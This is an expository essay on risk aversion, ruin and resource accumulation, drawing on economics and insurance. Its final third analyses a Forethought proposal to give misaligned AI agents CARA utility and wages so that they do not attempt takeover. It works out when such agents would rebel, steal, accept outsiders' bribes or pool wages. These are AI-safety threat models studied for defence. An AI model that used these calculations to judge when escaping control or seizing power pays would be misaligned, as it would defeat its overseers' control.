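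Samuelson thought his colleague had a different offer in mind, 100 bets of $2 against $1. The last column of this table gives the value of each offer to a CARA agent with α = 0.01.

| Offer | Expected gain | Worst loss | Chance of a loss | Value to the CARA agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $100 | 50% | −$36 |
| 100 bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.04% | −$3,554 |
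| 100 bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $100 | 0.04% | +$49 |

Splitting one risk into many small independent ones makes it safer, but adding more risks of the same size does not. An insurance company that insures twice as many ships also doubles its greatest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of its owners, each owner is safer.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, which would justify his colleague's answer. This rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose option X offers a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, option Y changes nothing, and option Z offers a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z, but Z has a 74% chance of beating X. Ranking options by growth rate avoids this problem because it assigns each option a single number.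 Still, the circularity shows that "you will probably finish ahead" is not, on its own, a sound reason to adopt a strategy.

### Risk aversion over a lifetime of choices

Samuelson's proof assumes expected utility. Some philosophers defend theories that allow another kind of caution, in which an agent gives extra weight to worse outcomes. The best known is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. In one simple version, the agent values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. It values a single $200-against-$100 bet at −$25, but values 100 of these bets together at about +$4,150 because luck largely evens out over the series. Like the colleague, it would therefore refuse one bet but accept 100.

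In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Johanna Thoma turns this into an objection to Buchak's theory. She argues that if rational agents judge each choice as part of a long course of action, the theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, so its special form of caution makes little practical difference. In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (2023), Orri Stefánsson adds that a risk-averse person who would accept a bundle of gambles may have reason to refuse each one when she has to take them one at a time. In the example, an agent that cannot commit to the whole series refuses the last bet, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first. It ends with nothing, although it would have valued the series at about $4,150.

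Hayden Wilkinson's *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* (2023) answers that long-run arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion. One reason to doubt such arguments is that luck evens out only if no single choice has much higher stakes than the rest. Suppose the agent in the example has accepted the 100 bets, and someone then offers it a coin toss that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000. It still refuses, because the small bets would hardly offset a $100,000 loss. A long run of choices can therefore remove an agent's caution about small repeated risks without removing its caution about ruin.

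### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters and his collaborators reopened the old argument by claiming that expected utility theory wrongly assumes ergodicity. Doctor and colleagues reply that it makes no such assumption. Expected utility theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, even for one person making one choice, and does not require anyone to receive the average or share winnings with copies of themselves. They add that only Peters's theory needs an assumption about ergodicity.

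The economists are right on this point. An agent can maximise expected utility when there is only one round, and if there are more, it can apply its utility function to the final result.

Doctor and colleagues also argue against the growth rate as a goal. In their example, someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance each time of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Virtually everyone would choose process B, which has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million, even though process A has the higher average growth rate.

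The example is artificial, since no real account can hold such small fractions of a cent, and over an endless run the disaster in process B would eventually happen. It is also equally an objection to logarithmic utility, which recommends process A too. But it shows that maximising growth and avoiding ruin can conflict, because maximising growth favours process A, which is certain to make the person penniless, over process B, which does so about three times in 10,000.

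Peters and Adamou accept that the two theories recommend the same behaviour when the utility function matches the ergodicity transformation for the dynamics. Doctor and colleagues accept that growth over time is central to many economic problems and that expected utility theory often fails to predict what people do. They suggest that researchers from the two approaches should work together on experiments involving both time and uncertainty.

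The argument continued in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that growth-optimal choice is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In their *Reply*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) read Ford and Kay as saying that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They concede that if this were true, the criticism would be justified and the theory's results trivial, but they maintain that uncertainty is large in the cases they model. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay respond that the reply misinterprets their paper and leaves their criticism unanswered.

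Growth maximisation can be stated as a preference. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out the axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for it to maximise the time-average growth of its wealth. An agent that satisfies them is coherent, but so is one with different preferences. The growth theory does have an advantage as a prediction, because it specifies a particular utility function for each environment, and experimenters can test whether people behave accordingly.

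### Experiments with additive and multiplicative gambles

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen over two days. Each day, participants received about $155 and watched a series of images that each changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other, it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles built from those images, without seeing the results as they played. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked 10 of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes.

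The growth theory predicts η = 0 for the additive gambles and η = 1 for the multiplicative ones. Participants shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility, but they were generally more risk-averse than the theory predicts.

Doctor and colleagues, who commented on an early version of the study, object that Meder and colleagues analysed each gamble as though participants received its outcome immediately. Participants actually received only a final payment, which the experimenters kept between zero and about $560. Multiplicative outcomes are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when unsure of the odds.

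In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found that people were more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics only when deciding under time pressure.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment designed to address the criticisms of the Copenhagen study. The researchers preregistered their plan and analysed data from 58 people, who each made 160 choices under each kind of dynamics. Wealth stayed visible on the screen and changed immediately after every choice, and payment was proportional to final wealth. The group estimate of η was 0.10 for additive gambles and 1.06 for multiplicative ones, and all 58 participants became more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics. People who were relatively cautious in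 one session also tended to be relatively cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

This is good evidence that people adapt to compounding within minutes. The team includes Peters and Hulme, so an independent replication would be valuable. As Skjold and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tests a narrow version of expected utility theory, in which each person applies one fixed utility function to every gamble separately.

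A fixed utility function over the final payment could produce a similar shift. Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for the payment alone. In the additive session, she holds 1,000 points and is sure to gain 5,000 more from later gambles. She will treat a small gamble now as if she had 6,000 points, so her estimated η will be about 0.17. In the multiplicative session, later gambles multiply whatever she has instead of adding a fixed amount, so her estimated η will be 1. This explanation predicts that the difference will shrink during a session as fewer gains remain. Skjold and colleagues found the shift in both halves of the sessions, which is some evidence against it.

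Even a perfect result would describe how people behave. It would not show that someone with another utility function is making a mistake.

### Caution as a design choice

A human investor already has preferences, but the developers of an AI agent choose the objective they train it to pursue. Even Baumann and colleagues, who favour the growth approach, make only a conditional case against expected value, saying that it is a poor objective if we care about how an individual agent performs in use. That concern is a preference of the developer, and if the developer doesn't have it, the mathematics doesn't require the agent to have it either.

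Intelligence alone would not make the agent cautious. An agent with η = 0.5 could understand every theorem about Kelly betting and still stake 38% of its wealth. It would know that it was almost sure to end up poorer than the Kelly bettor and accept that for the small chance of an enormous gain. A developer who wants it to stake less has to give it different preferences or limit its bets from outside.

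This does not apply to every kind of caution. The far-sighted delivery robot avoided the crowd while maximising plain expected value, because being destroyed would have prevented it from making future deliveries. Expected utility theory fully accounts for that reason. The developer has to choose any caution beyond that, such as a willingness to give up expected points for a steadier income.

A developer could choose the policy least likely to fall short of a target growth rate, instead of starting with a utility function. Eden and colleagues cite a result by Michael Stutzer that, over a long horizon, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility with CRRA. The developer then chooses a target instead of η.

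Treating caution as a preference also gives the developer more freedom than the growth argument does. The caution of Kelly's gambler comes with a desire for more wealth. A developer could instead choose a utility function that levels off, so that the agent dislikes losses and sees little value in becoming very rich.

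## The argument that avoiding ruin leads to accumulating resources

A utility function that levels off limits accumulation less than one might expect. Economists who study saving and insurance find that cautious agents hold more than they currently need because the future is uncertain, and they call the extra amount precautionary saving. This is the most serious objection to separability, because an agent can have a reason to save this way without valuing wealth for its own sake.

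### Saving for a bad year

Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, distinguishes risky income from risky savings. When income is risky, savings are the one certain part of what the agent will have later, so under plausible assumptions more risk leads to more saving. When the savings themselves are risky, saving more also means a bigger possible loss, so more risk can either raise or lower saving. Sandmo uses this distinction to reconcile two economists who seem to disagree. Kenneth Boulding, who had risky income in mind, expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall, who had risky savings in mind, thought that insecurity had made people in earlier times save less, because a peasant who lost his small store of wealth to "a stronger hand" was a warning to his neighbours.

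Under CRRA utility, riskier returns make an agent save less if η is below 1, more if η is above 1, and the same amount if η = 1. An agent with Kelly's logarithmic utility, for which η = 1, therefore has no reason to save more just because its investments have become riskier. Its precautionary saving comes from risks to income that doesn't depend on how much it saves.

Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, had already found that risk aversion alone does not make income risk raise saving. Precautionary saving also requires the value of an extra dollar to fall more and more slowly as the agent gets richer. A bad year then raises the value of a spare dollar by more than a good year lowers it, so uncertainty makes a spare dollar worth more on average. In 1990, Miles Kimball named this property prudence and measured it by

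$$-\frac{u'''(w)}{u''(w)}$$

Multiplying this number by half the variance of income gives roughly the guaranteed cut in future income that would raise saving as much as the risk does.

An agent can be risk-averse without being prudent. With quadratic utility, the value of an extra dollar falls linearly, so prudence is zero. The agent turns down fair gambles but saves nothing extra when its income becomes uncertain. Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, calls some features of quadratic utility unattractive, including a "bliss point" beyond which more consumption makes the agent worse off. A bliss point describes people poorly, but the designer of an AI agent might want one.

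CARA utility does produce precautionary saving, and a two-period case shows how much. Suppose there is no interest or discounting. The agent has x dollars now and will receive an income Y later, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It chooses the saving s at which an extra dollar is worth the same in both periods:

$$e^{-\alpha(x-s)} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha(Y+s)}\right] = e^{-\alpha(\mu+s)+\alpha^2\sigma^2/2}$$

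Taking logarithms gives

$$s = \frac{x-\mu}{2} + \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{4}$$

The first term evens out spending between the two periods, and the agent would save that much even if it faced no risk. The second term is the precautionary saving, which is $25 when α = 0.01 and σ = $100. Since x doesn't appear in it, an agent with a million dollars adds the same $25 as an agent with a thousand. Doubling σ to $200 raises the precautionary saving to $100.

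A logarithmic agent's precautionary saving shrinks as it gets richer. Suppose the agent would spend the same amount in each of two periods, but a coin toss will now either raise or lower its income in the second period by $100. The agent saves about $22 extra if it would have spent $200 per period, $5 if it would have spent $1,000, and 50 cents if it would have spent $10,000. The CARA agent saves about $22 extra in all three cases.

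A developer could reasonably ignore these small sums. But an agent that faces new risks every year can keep adding to its reserve, so the important question is whether it ever stops.

### Whether the reserve has a ceiling

In Carroll's buffer-stock model, households stop accumulating savings when they reach a target level of wealth. Their income fluctuates from year to year, with a 0.5% chance each year of falling to zero. They also expect it to grow by 3% a year, and without risk they would borrow to enjoy some of that growth early, which Carroll calls impatience. As a household's savings run down, its precautionary motive to save gets stronger, until at the target it exactly offsets the impatience. A household with more than the target spends the excess, and one with less rebuilds its savings.

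With η = 2, average wealth settles at 0.43 of a year's income, or about five months' income. The households are allowed to borrow but never do, because each wants to enter the next year with some savings in case its income disappears.

Carroll also varied the conditions. This table gives average wealth in years of income.

| Conditions | Income grows 3% a year | Income does not grow |
|---|---|---|
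| Income can fall to zero | 0.43 | 2.26 |
| Income never falls below half, no borrowing | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| Income never falls below half, may borrow 0.3 of a year's income | −0.03 | 1.94 |

A safety net cuts the impatient household's reserve by about a third, and each dollar of available credit then reduces the rest by almost a dollar. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an owner who reliably tops up its account. But the safety net barely changes the reserves of households without income growth, which are much more patient and hold more than two years' income either way.

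Real households seem to save this way. *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1998) estimates that 39% to 46% of the wealth in a sample of American households exists because some of them face more income uncertainty than others. The researchers reached this estimate by using a buffer-stock model to simulate how much people would own if everyone's income were as safe as that of the safest group.

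The target is a ratio of wealth to income, so an agent whose income keeps growing will keep enlarging its reserve. In *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, Carroll and Shanker (2025) work out when an individual agent has a target. Roughly, if the agent faced no risk, it would have to want its spending to grow more slowly than its income, with an allowance for permanent changes in income. This condition, which they call strong growth impatience, stops the ratio from growing without bound.

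A patient enough agent may accumulate resources without limit. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, study a consumer who lives forever and discounts the future. When the long-run interest rate equals the consumer's discount rate, consumption generally settles at a finite level if income is certain, but grows without bound with probability one if income is random enough. Savings must then also grow without bound to pay for that consumption.

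Suppose instead that consumption settled at some finite level. Savings would then have to absorb every later surprise in income. Because these surprises never stop, savings would eventually either fall below what the budget allows or grow without limit. If they grew without limit, the consumer could afford to spend more, so the original level was not the best one.

Chamberlain and Wilson assume that utility has an upper limit. CARA utility has one, so a CARA agent can satisfy their conditions and still accumulate wealth forever. Extra wealth becomes almost worthless to it, but it discounts the future too little to spend down its savings.

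The far-sightedness that kept the delivery robot out of the crowd can therefore also remove the limit on how large a reserve an agent builds. This depends largely on whether the reserve earns a return. Spare batteries earn none, so even slight discounting gives a robot some reason to stop adding to them. Money in an investment account may earn more than the agent's discount rate, in which case discounting gives the agent no reason to stop.

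### An insurer's reserve

Insurers face the threat of ruin directly, and the standard mathematical treatment of it goes back to the Swedish actuaries Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with a reserve u. Premiums arrive at a steady rate, while claims arrive at random times and vary in size. Ruin happens when the claims first push the reserve below zero. Suppose that claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that premiums exceed expected claims by 20%. The chance that ruin ever happens is

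$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1.2}\,e^{-0.2u/1.2} \approx 0.833\,e^{-u/6}$$

Solving for u gives the reserve needed for each tolerated chance of ruin.

| Tolerated chance of ruin | Starting reserve, in average claims |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 27 |
| 0.5% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 40 |
| 0.01% | 54 |
| 0 | No finite reserve is enough |

Each tenfold cut in the risk of ruin requires adding about 14 average claims to the reserve. An insurer with a fixed risk tolerance can calculate a finite reserve and start business with it, but one instructed to make ruin as unlikely as possible always has a reason to add more.

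But these tolerances cover all future time and assume that the insurer keeps every profit. Its reserve then keeps growing, on average by 0.2 of an average claim for each claim it pays. An insurer that starts with a reserve of 31 average claims and keeps its profits has a 99.5% chance of never failing. If it instead pays out any profit that would take the reserve above that level, it will certainly fail eventually, after about 6,100 claims on average. At 30 claims a year, that is about 200 years, or roughly a 0.5% chance of ruin in any one year.

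So the reserve can stay limited only if the tolerance applies to a limited period. For example, Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires enough capital to cover the coming year's losses with 99.5% probability. An insurer that ran the full 0.5% risk every year would have a 39% chance of failing within a century. An agent in the insurer's position that refuses to accept eventual ruin has to keep accumulating resources, unless it can leave the business.

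The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti pointed out in 1957 that judging an insurer by its long-run chance of ruin leads to this result, which is unrealistic because real companies do not let their surpluses grow forever. He proposed that a company should maximise the expected discounted value of the dividends it pays before ruin. In his simple model, the best policy is to keep all profits until the reserve reaches a fixed barrier and pay out everything above it. Survival matters in this model only because ruin would end the dividends, much as destruction would end the robot's deliveries.

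For the insurer with 30 claims a year, this rule puts the barrier at about 24 average claims if the owners discount dividends at 10% a year, and at about 39 if they discount at 3%. The insurer lasts 61 years on average in the first case and about 850 in the second. As the discount rate approaches zero, the barrier rises without limit. As in the saving models, more patient owners hold larger reserves, but under de Finetti's rule the insurer pays out any surplus above the barrier as dividends. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to spend the surplus on its task or return it to its owner.

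Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, compares an agent that wants only to survive with one that also has other aims. Each agent chooses how fast its wealth grows on average and how much it fluctuates, and every choice carries some risk. The agent that wants only to survive takes the same action at every level of wealth, so it is as careful with a billion dollars as with ten. If it barely discounts the future, that action is the one with the highest ratio of average growth to variance.

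Unlike a survival-maximiser, an agent with other aims will, as it gets richer, either accept larger fluctuations or settle for slower growth and a worse ratio of growth to variance, in return for immediate benefits. Its chance of ruin still falls towards zero as its wealth grows, but more slowly than the survival-maximiser's. An agent that avoids ruin for the sake of a task can therefore come to have better uses for its resources than further safety, unlike one whose only goal is survival.

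### Cautious investors and market dominance

An agent could also end up with most of the wealth in a market just by betting well. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a passage by the economist Armen Alchian, who held that the economy selects whoever makes a profit, whatever their reasoning or motive. If so, an agent's lack of interest in power would not stop it from becoming powerful.

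Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested this idea in a model of investors in their 1992 paper, *Evolution and Market Behavior*. Each asset in the model pays out in only one state of the world, and the investors' own purchases set the prices. If all investors save the same share of their wealth, the investor whose wealth has the highest expected logarithmic growth eventually owns almost everything. Investors maximize this growth by dividing their wealth among the assets in proportion to the true probabilities of the states.

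Suppose one of two assets, A and B, pays out each round, and A pays out 60% of the time. A growth-optimal investor puts 60% of its wealth in A and 40% in B, while a rival with the same starting wealth splits its money evenly. Each round multiplies the ratio of the growth-optimal investor's wealth to the rival's by 1.2 or 0.8, the same factors as for Kelly's gambler with a 20% stake. The growth-optimal investor typically owns 88% of the market after 100 rounds and over 99.99% after 500. A reckless rival who puts 90% in A falls behind the growth-optimal investor about 15 times as fast as the one who splits evenly.

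So caution and accumulation go together here, and wealth at that scale also brings influence over others, because an investor that owns nearly the whole market largely determines the prices at which everyone else trades. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, quotes later research that reaches a similar result for markets where investors cannot bet on every outcome separately. Once the Kelly rule sets the prices, no other rule makes wealth grow faster.

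The result depends heavily on investors saving at the same rate. In the example, the growth-optimal investor gains about 2% per round on the rival that splits evenly, so it would fall behind if it gave away 3% of its wealth every round and the rival gave away nothing. Later models by Alvaro Sandroni, and by Blume and Easley, also let investors choose how much to save. In markets where investors can insure against every outcome and total income stays bounded, among equally patient investors only those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk. An accurate forecaster that reinvests enough can therefore come to dominate such a market without Kelly's form of caution.

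### Protection without a reserve

Building a reserve is only one way to avoid ruin, and the models above leave out most of the others. Carroll's households cannot buy insurance against losing their income, and Dutta's agent has no safe option to switch to. Where such alternatives exist, a cautious agent will often give up less by using them than by building a reserve.

Insurance is usually cheaper than a reserve as protection against rare, large losses. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of losing $10,000. Full insurance priced at 20% above the expected loss costs $120 a year, which is $20 more than the average loss. A $10,000 reserve that could have earned an extra 5% elsewhere costs $500 a year on top of the losses themselves. At these rates, insurance is cheaper whenever the yearly chance of the loss is below 25%. A reserve is better suited to small, frequent losses. It is also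 the only option if nobody will sell the insurance or if the disaster would bankrupt the insurer too.

Diversifying takes few resources when an agent can find independent sources of income. If the CARA agent divides its income equally among four such sources, each as risky for its size as the original, σ falls from $100 to $50 and its precautionary saving falls from $25 to $6.25. Diversifying does not protect against a shock that hits all four sources at once.

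Declining a risk means giving up the profit it would have brought, so declining is the best protection when a safe alternative is nearly as good. An insurer whose customers pay 20% above their expected claims needs a starting reserve of 31 average claims to keep its chance of ruin at 0.5%. If it accepted only customers who pay 40% above their expected claims, it would need a reserve of 17. It could also keep its present customers and pass half of every claim and every premium to another insurer, which would halve both the reserve it needs and its expected profit.

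An agent that withdraws altogether gives up all its future earnings, so it loses little by withdrawing near the end of a task. A trading program could sell its holdings when its job is nearly done and return the money to its owner. If its objective treats stopping as ruin, though, the program loses this option and gains a reason to preserve itself.

These alternatives weaken the case against separability without removing it. Each covers only risks that someone has foreseen, whereas a reserve of money can pay for almost anything that goes wrong. A prudent agent facing uncertainty will usually want some of that flexibility, which also makes the reserve a form of power.

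Even so, an agent can hold a reserve without controlling anyone. An insurer with enough in the bank to pay 31 average claims cannot tell its customers what to do, and the regulator can still close it. Control over other people helps to prevent ruin mainly when those people are the danger, or when they own something the agent needs. Marshall's peasant was in danger from other people, because in Marshall's account the rich could defend their savings and the poor could not. The risk of robbery gives a farmer a reason to want weapons as well as grain, which he would not have if his property were safe. Whether a cautious agent goes beyond holding a reserve therefore depends partly on who can take the reserve away and whether the agent could stop them.

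## The proposal to make AI agents risk-averse in resources

A developer who cannot stop an agent from wanting resources might still make it unwilling to gamble for them. Forethought proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar much less than the last, and then paying them for their work. Such an agent would risk losing its income if it tried to seize power and would gain little from a fortune if it succeeded, so its caution would discourage it from trying.

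The proposal is a failsafe for misaligned agents, which have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. If it openly starts making them, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so its best hope is to escape human control. If it earns no wages, it has little to lose if the attempt fails.

Wages alone would not stop a risk-neutral agent from attempting a takeover. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. An agent with that much could soon seize the rest, and it would have little reason to believe the offer.

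A risk-averse agent might accept far less, even if it wants only paperclips and values money only as a means of getting them. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility over the agent's total wealth, including the present value of its expected future payments.

### Deriving the payment

With α = 0.01, the agent's utility is 0 at $0 and approaches 1 as it gets richer. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Even owning the whole universe would not raise the agent's utility above 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5.

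If the agent cooperates, it expects humans to pay it x dollars with probability 51% and to break their promise with probability 49%. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right) > 0.5$$

This requires $e^{-0.01x}$ to be below 1/51, so

$$x > 100\ln 51 \approx 393.18$$

Forethought rounds this up to $394. That amount already gives the agent 98% of the utility it could ever have, so it would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe, though this preference seems absurd to a human.

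More generally, let q be the chance that humans pay and p the chance that rebellion succeeds. For an unlimited prize, the necessary payment is

$$x = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}$$

If q is no higher than p, no payment is enough. The agent's trust in the offer therefore matters more than the amount.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is worth about as much as a permanent wage of 10¢ a day. Forethought suggests paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more. Paying more would allow for mistakes about the agent's attitudes, and might be the ethical choice if AI systems turn out to have interests.

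### Why logarithmic utility does not work as well

An agent with Kelly's logarithmic utility is also risk-averse, but its utility has no upper limit. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves its wealth w unchanged and a successful one multiplies it by 10²⁰. With the same probabilities as before, a payment that raises its wealth to y is enough only if

$$0.51\ln\frac{y}{w} > 0.5\ln 10^{20}$$

The solution is about 4 × 10¹⁹ times w, or 40% of "everything", which is the prize of 10²² dollars for successful rebellion. The table shows the payment needed at different levels of trust for three agents that each have $100.

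| Agent's trust that humans will pay | Risk-neutral agent | Logarithmic agent | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of everything | 40% of everything | $393 |
| 60% | 83% of everything | 0.05% of everything | $179 |
| 75% | 67% of everything | $2,200 trillion | $110 |
| 90% | 56% of everything | $13 trillion | $81 |
| 100% | 50% of everything | $1 trillion | $69 |

Trust greatly lowers the logarithmic agent's price, but even with complete trust the price is a trillion dollars. A bigger prize would raise it further but would hardly change the CARA agent's price.

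The logarithmic agent instead refuses any risk of failure if failure would leave it with exactly zero and cooperating is certain to leave it with something. But even one cent in a hidden account would make the agent with $100 prefer the 50% gamble to keeping its money.

An upper limit on utility removes the dependence on the size of the prize, and CRRA with η = 2 provides such a limit, as CARA does. In the first example, where failure leaves the agent's wealth unchanged, a CRRA agent with η = 2 cooperates for a 51% chance of having 51 times its present wealth, which is $5,100 if it starts with $100 but $51 million if it starts with $1 million. The payment a CARA agent requires does not rise as it gets richer, which is one of Forethought's main reasons for preferring CARA.

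Economists find a similar contrast when they model a whole society's choices. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper, considers a planner deciding how much extinction risk to accept for the faster growth that advanced AI could bring. The planner accepts almost none with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 or 2, but is much more willing to take the risk with a coefficient of 0.7 or 1, where utility has no upper limit.

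Even the CARA agent is cautious only if it has something to lose by failing. Suppose it has a guaranteed salary with a present value of $800 and would lose everything if it failed. Its utility is already 0.9997, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. If it could keep the salary after a failed attempt, it would rebel however small its chance of success.

### How risk-averse to make the agent

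A higher α makes takeover even less attractive, but it also makes small thefts more tempting. Forethought gives the example of an agent that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The agent cooperates if α is 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.072.

A much lower α can still prevent rebellion. With α = 0.000001, the agent is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums and treats a sure $1,000 as roughly equal to a 50% chance of $2,001. Humans would have to offer it about $3.94 million to prevent the 50% takeover attempt, equivalent to a wage of about $1,000 a day. They could perhaps afford that if the agent does very valuable work. Developers can therefore aim for a wide range of α values, but they need to know roughly which one they have reached.

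### Agents that expect to succeed

No payment will deter an agent that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success and 99% sure of payment will rebel even with α = 0.01. Forethought accepts this limit and expects the proposal to help mainly with weaker agents. Such agents might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test, or that someone is watching. Humans could pay them to reveal their goals and to do the research needed to align stronger systems.

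Critics in online discussions of the proposal worry that it would only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. A risk-neutral agent might try early and fail, which would alert everyone to the danger, whereas a risk-averse agent would accept its wages and wait.

Defenders of the proposal answer that humans can learn from failed attempts only by running a real risk that an attempt succeeds. They also suggest a safer way to expose misalignment. Someone could give an agent $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promise not to punish it for doing anything else. If the agent spends the money on its own goals, that is evidence of misalignment.

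The critics doubt that such evidence would persuade people as well as a failed takeover would. They also worry that developers would refuse to deploy a model that accepts deals and would keep retraining it until it stopped accepting them, which could select for more dangerous motives. The delay is valuable only if people use it, and we cannot infer from the CARA calculation whether they will.

### Preventing catastrophes and reducing uncertainty

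A ruin-averse agent might also want control as protection against disaster. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. With α = 0.01, the utility of a loss of 2,000 units is about −485 million. The agent would turn down an almost certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. Its caution could therefore give it a reason to seize power if doing so made such losses less likely.

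Forethought responds with the example of an agent that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Each dollar lets it make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. If the agent cooperates, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling reduces that chance to 10%, because a successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe.

The agent still prefers to cooperate because its wages can partly offset the catastrophe. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of payment, it faces a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe partly offset by 394 blue paperclips. Under CARA, those 394 paperclips remove about 98% of the lost utility. Cooperating is therefore about as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than the 10% chance from rebelling.

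But this only works if the agent can still receive and use its wages during the catastrophe. If the catastrophe also stopped the payments, cooperating would leave the agent facing the full 20% risk, and it would rebel no matter how much humans offered. An agent that fears its own destruction is in much the same position, because it cannot spend wages after being destroyed.

Instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe raise a similar problem. Forethought calculates that an agent with a 50% chance of receiving and spending its wages in a catastrophe will tolerate roughly a doubling of the risk. With a 90% chance, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. It might refuse instructions that raise a tiny risk a thousandfold unless it is more than 99.9% sure it could use its wages.

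An agent's other goals can make this worse. An agent that cares only about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with unrestricted welfare maximisation, and to train agents to respect instructions, laws and rules.

Takeover might also attract a cautious agent because it would make the future more predictable. Suppose an agent spends its wages on paperclips. Its purchases could affect which people meet, which children are born and which companies exist decades later, and so unpredictably change the world's future supply of paperclips. If the agent controlled the world, it could remove much of this uncertainty.

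Forethought finds that this motive adds little to the necessary payment. If successful rebellion would produce 1,000 extra paperclips, the agent needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips to cooperate without long-run uncertainty, and enough for at most 393.18 with it. Uncertainty makes cooperating worse, but it makes failed rebellion worse by the same factor. Successful rebellion already gives close to the maximum utility, so making its results more predictable adds almost nothing.

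That calculation assumes that the uncertainty is equally bad after cooperation and after failed rebellion, and at 51% trust the result is fragile if this assumption is wrong. Suppose the uncertainty is very large in both cases and multiplies the agent's losses. If the multiplier is about 2% larger after cooperation than after failed rebellion, no payment is enough to make the agent cooperate. At 99% trust, the multiplier after cooperation would have to be about 50 times the one after failed rebellion, so the result is fairly robust for an agent that trusts its developers.

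### Outside bidders and accumulated wages

If developers can buy an agent's cooperation for a few hundred dollars, a criminal or another AI system might try to buy it too. Forethought replies that the developers' greater credibility protects them. If the agent thinks the developers have a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it will stay with the developers, even if the outsider offers the universe.

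But if the agent trusts the outsider more, the developers cannot make up for that by offering more money. They can try to earn its trust by making public commitments and building a record of paying, and the agent may suspect that an outsider's offer is a test. However, developers who make many false offers during testing could reduce the agent's trust in their real ones.

The agent could also save its wages and use them to gain influence. Forethought considers the danger small because the wages are small and the agent would avoid risky investments. Forethought also proposes that developers vet the agent's purchases and shut it down if it uses money suspiciously.

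The payments could still add up to a large sum. Forethought recommends paying each running copy of a model, in case copies don't care about one another's wages. At the minimum of 10¢ a day, a million copies would receive about $37 million a year. At a thousand times that rate, which Forethought allows, they would receive about $37 billion. Copies willing to pool their money could have considerable influence even if each had little.

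A patient CARA agent can avoid risky investments and still keep accumulating wealth if safe assets earn enough. An agent that discounts the future at 10% a year, as in Forethought's wage example, would have less reason to save unless safe returns were unusually high.

Forethought concedes that it might be better to create agents that don't care about acquiring resources at all. It doubts that developers can do this reliably, because resources help with almost any goal and with many training tasks. It therefore proposes leaving the desire for resources in place and making risky ways of satisfying it unattractive to the agents.

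### Getting useful work from a cautious agent

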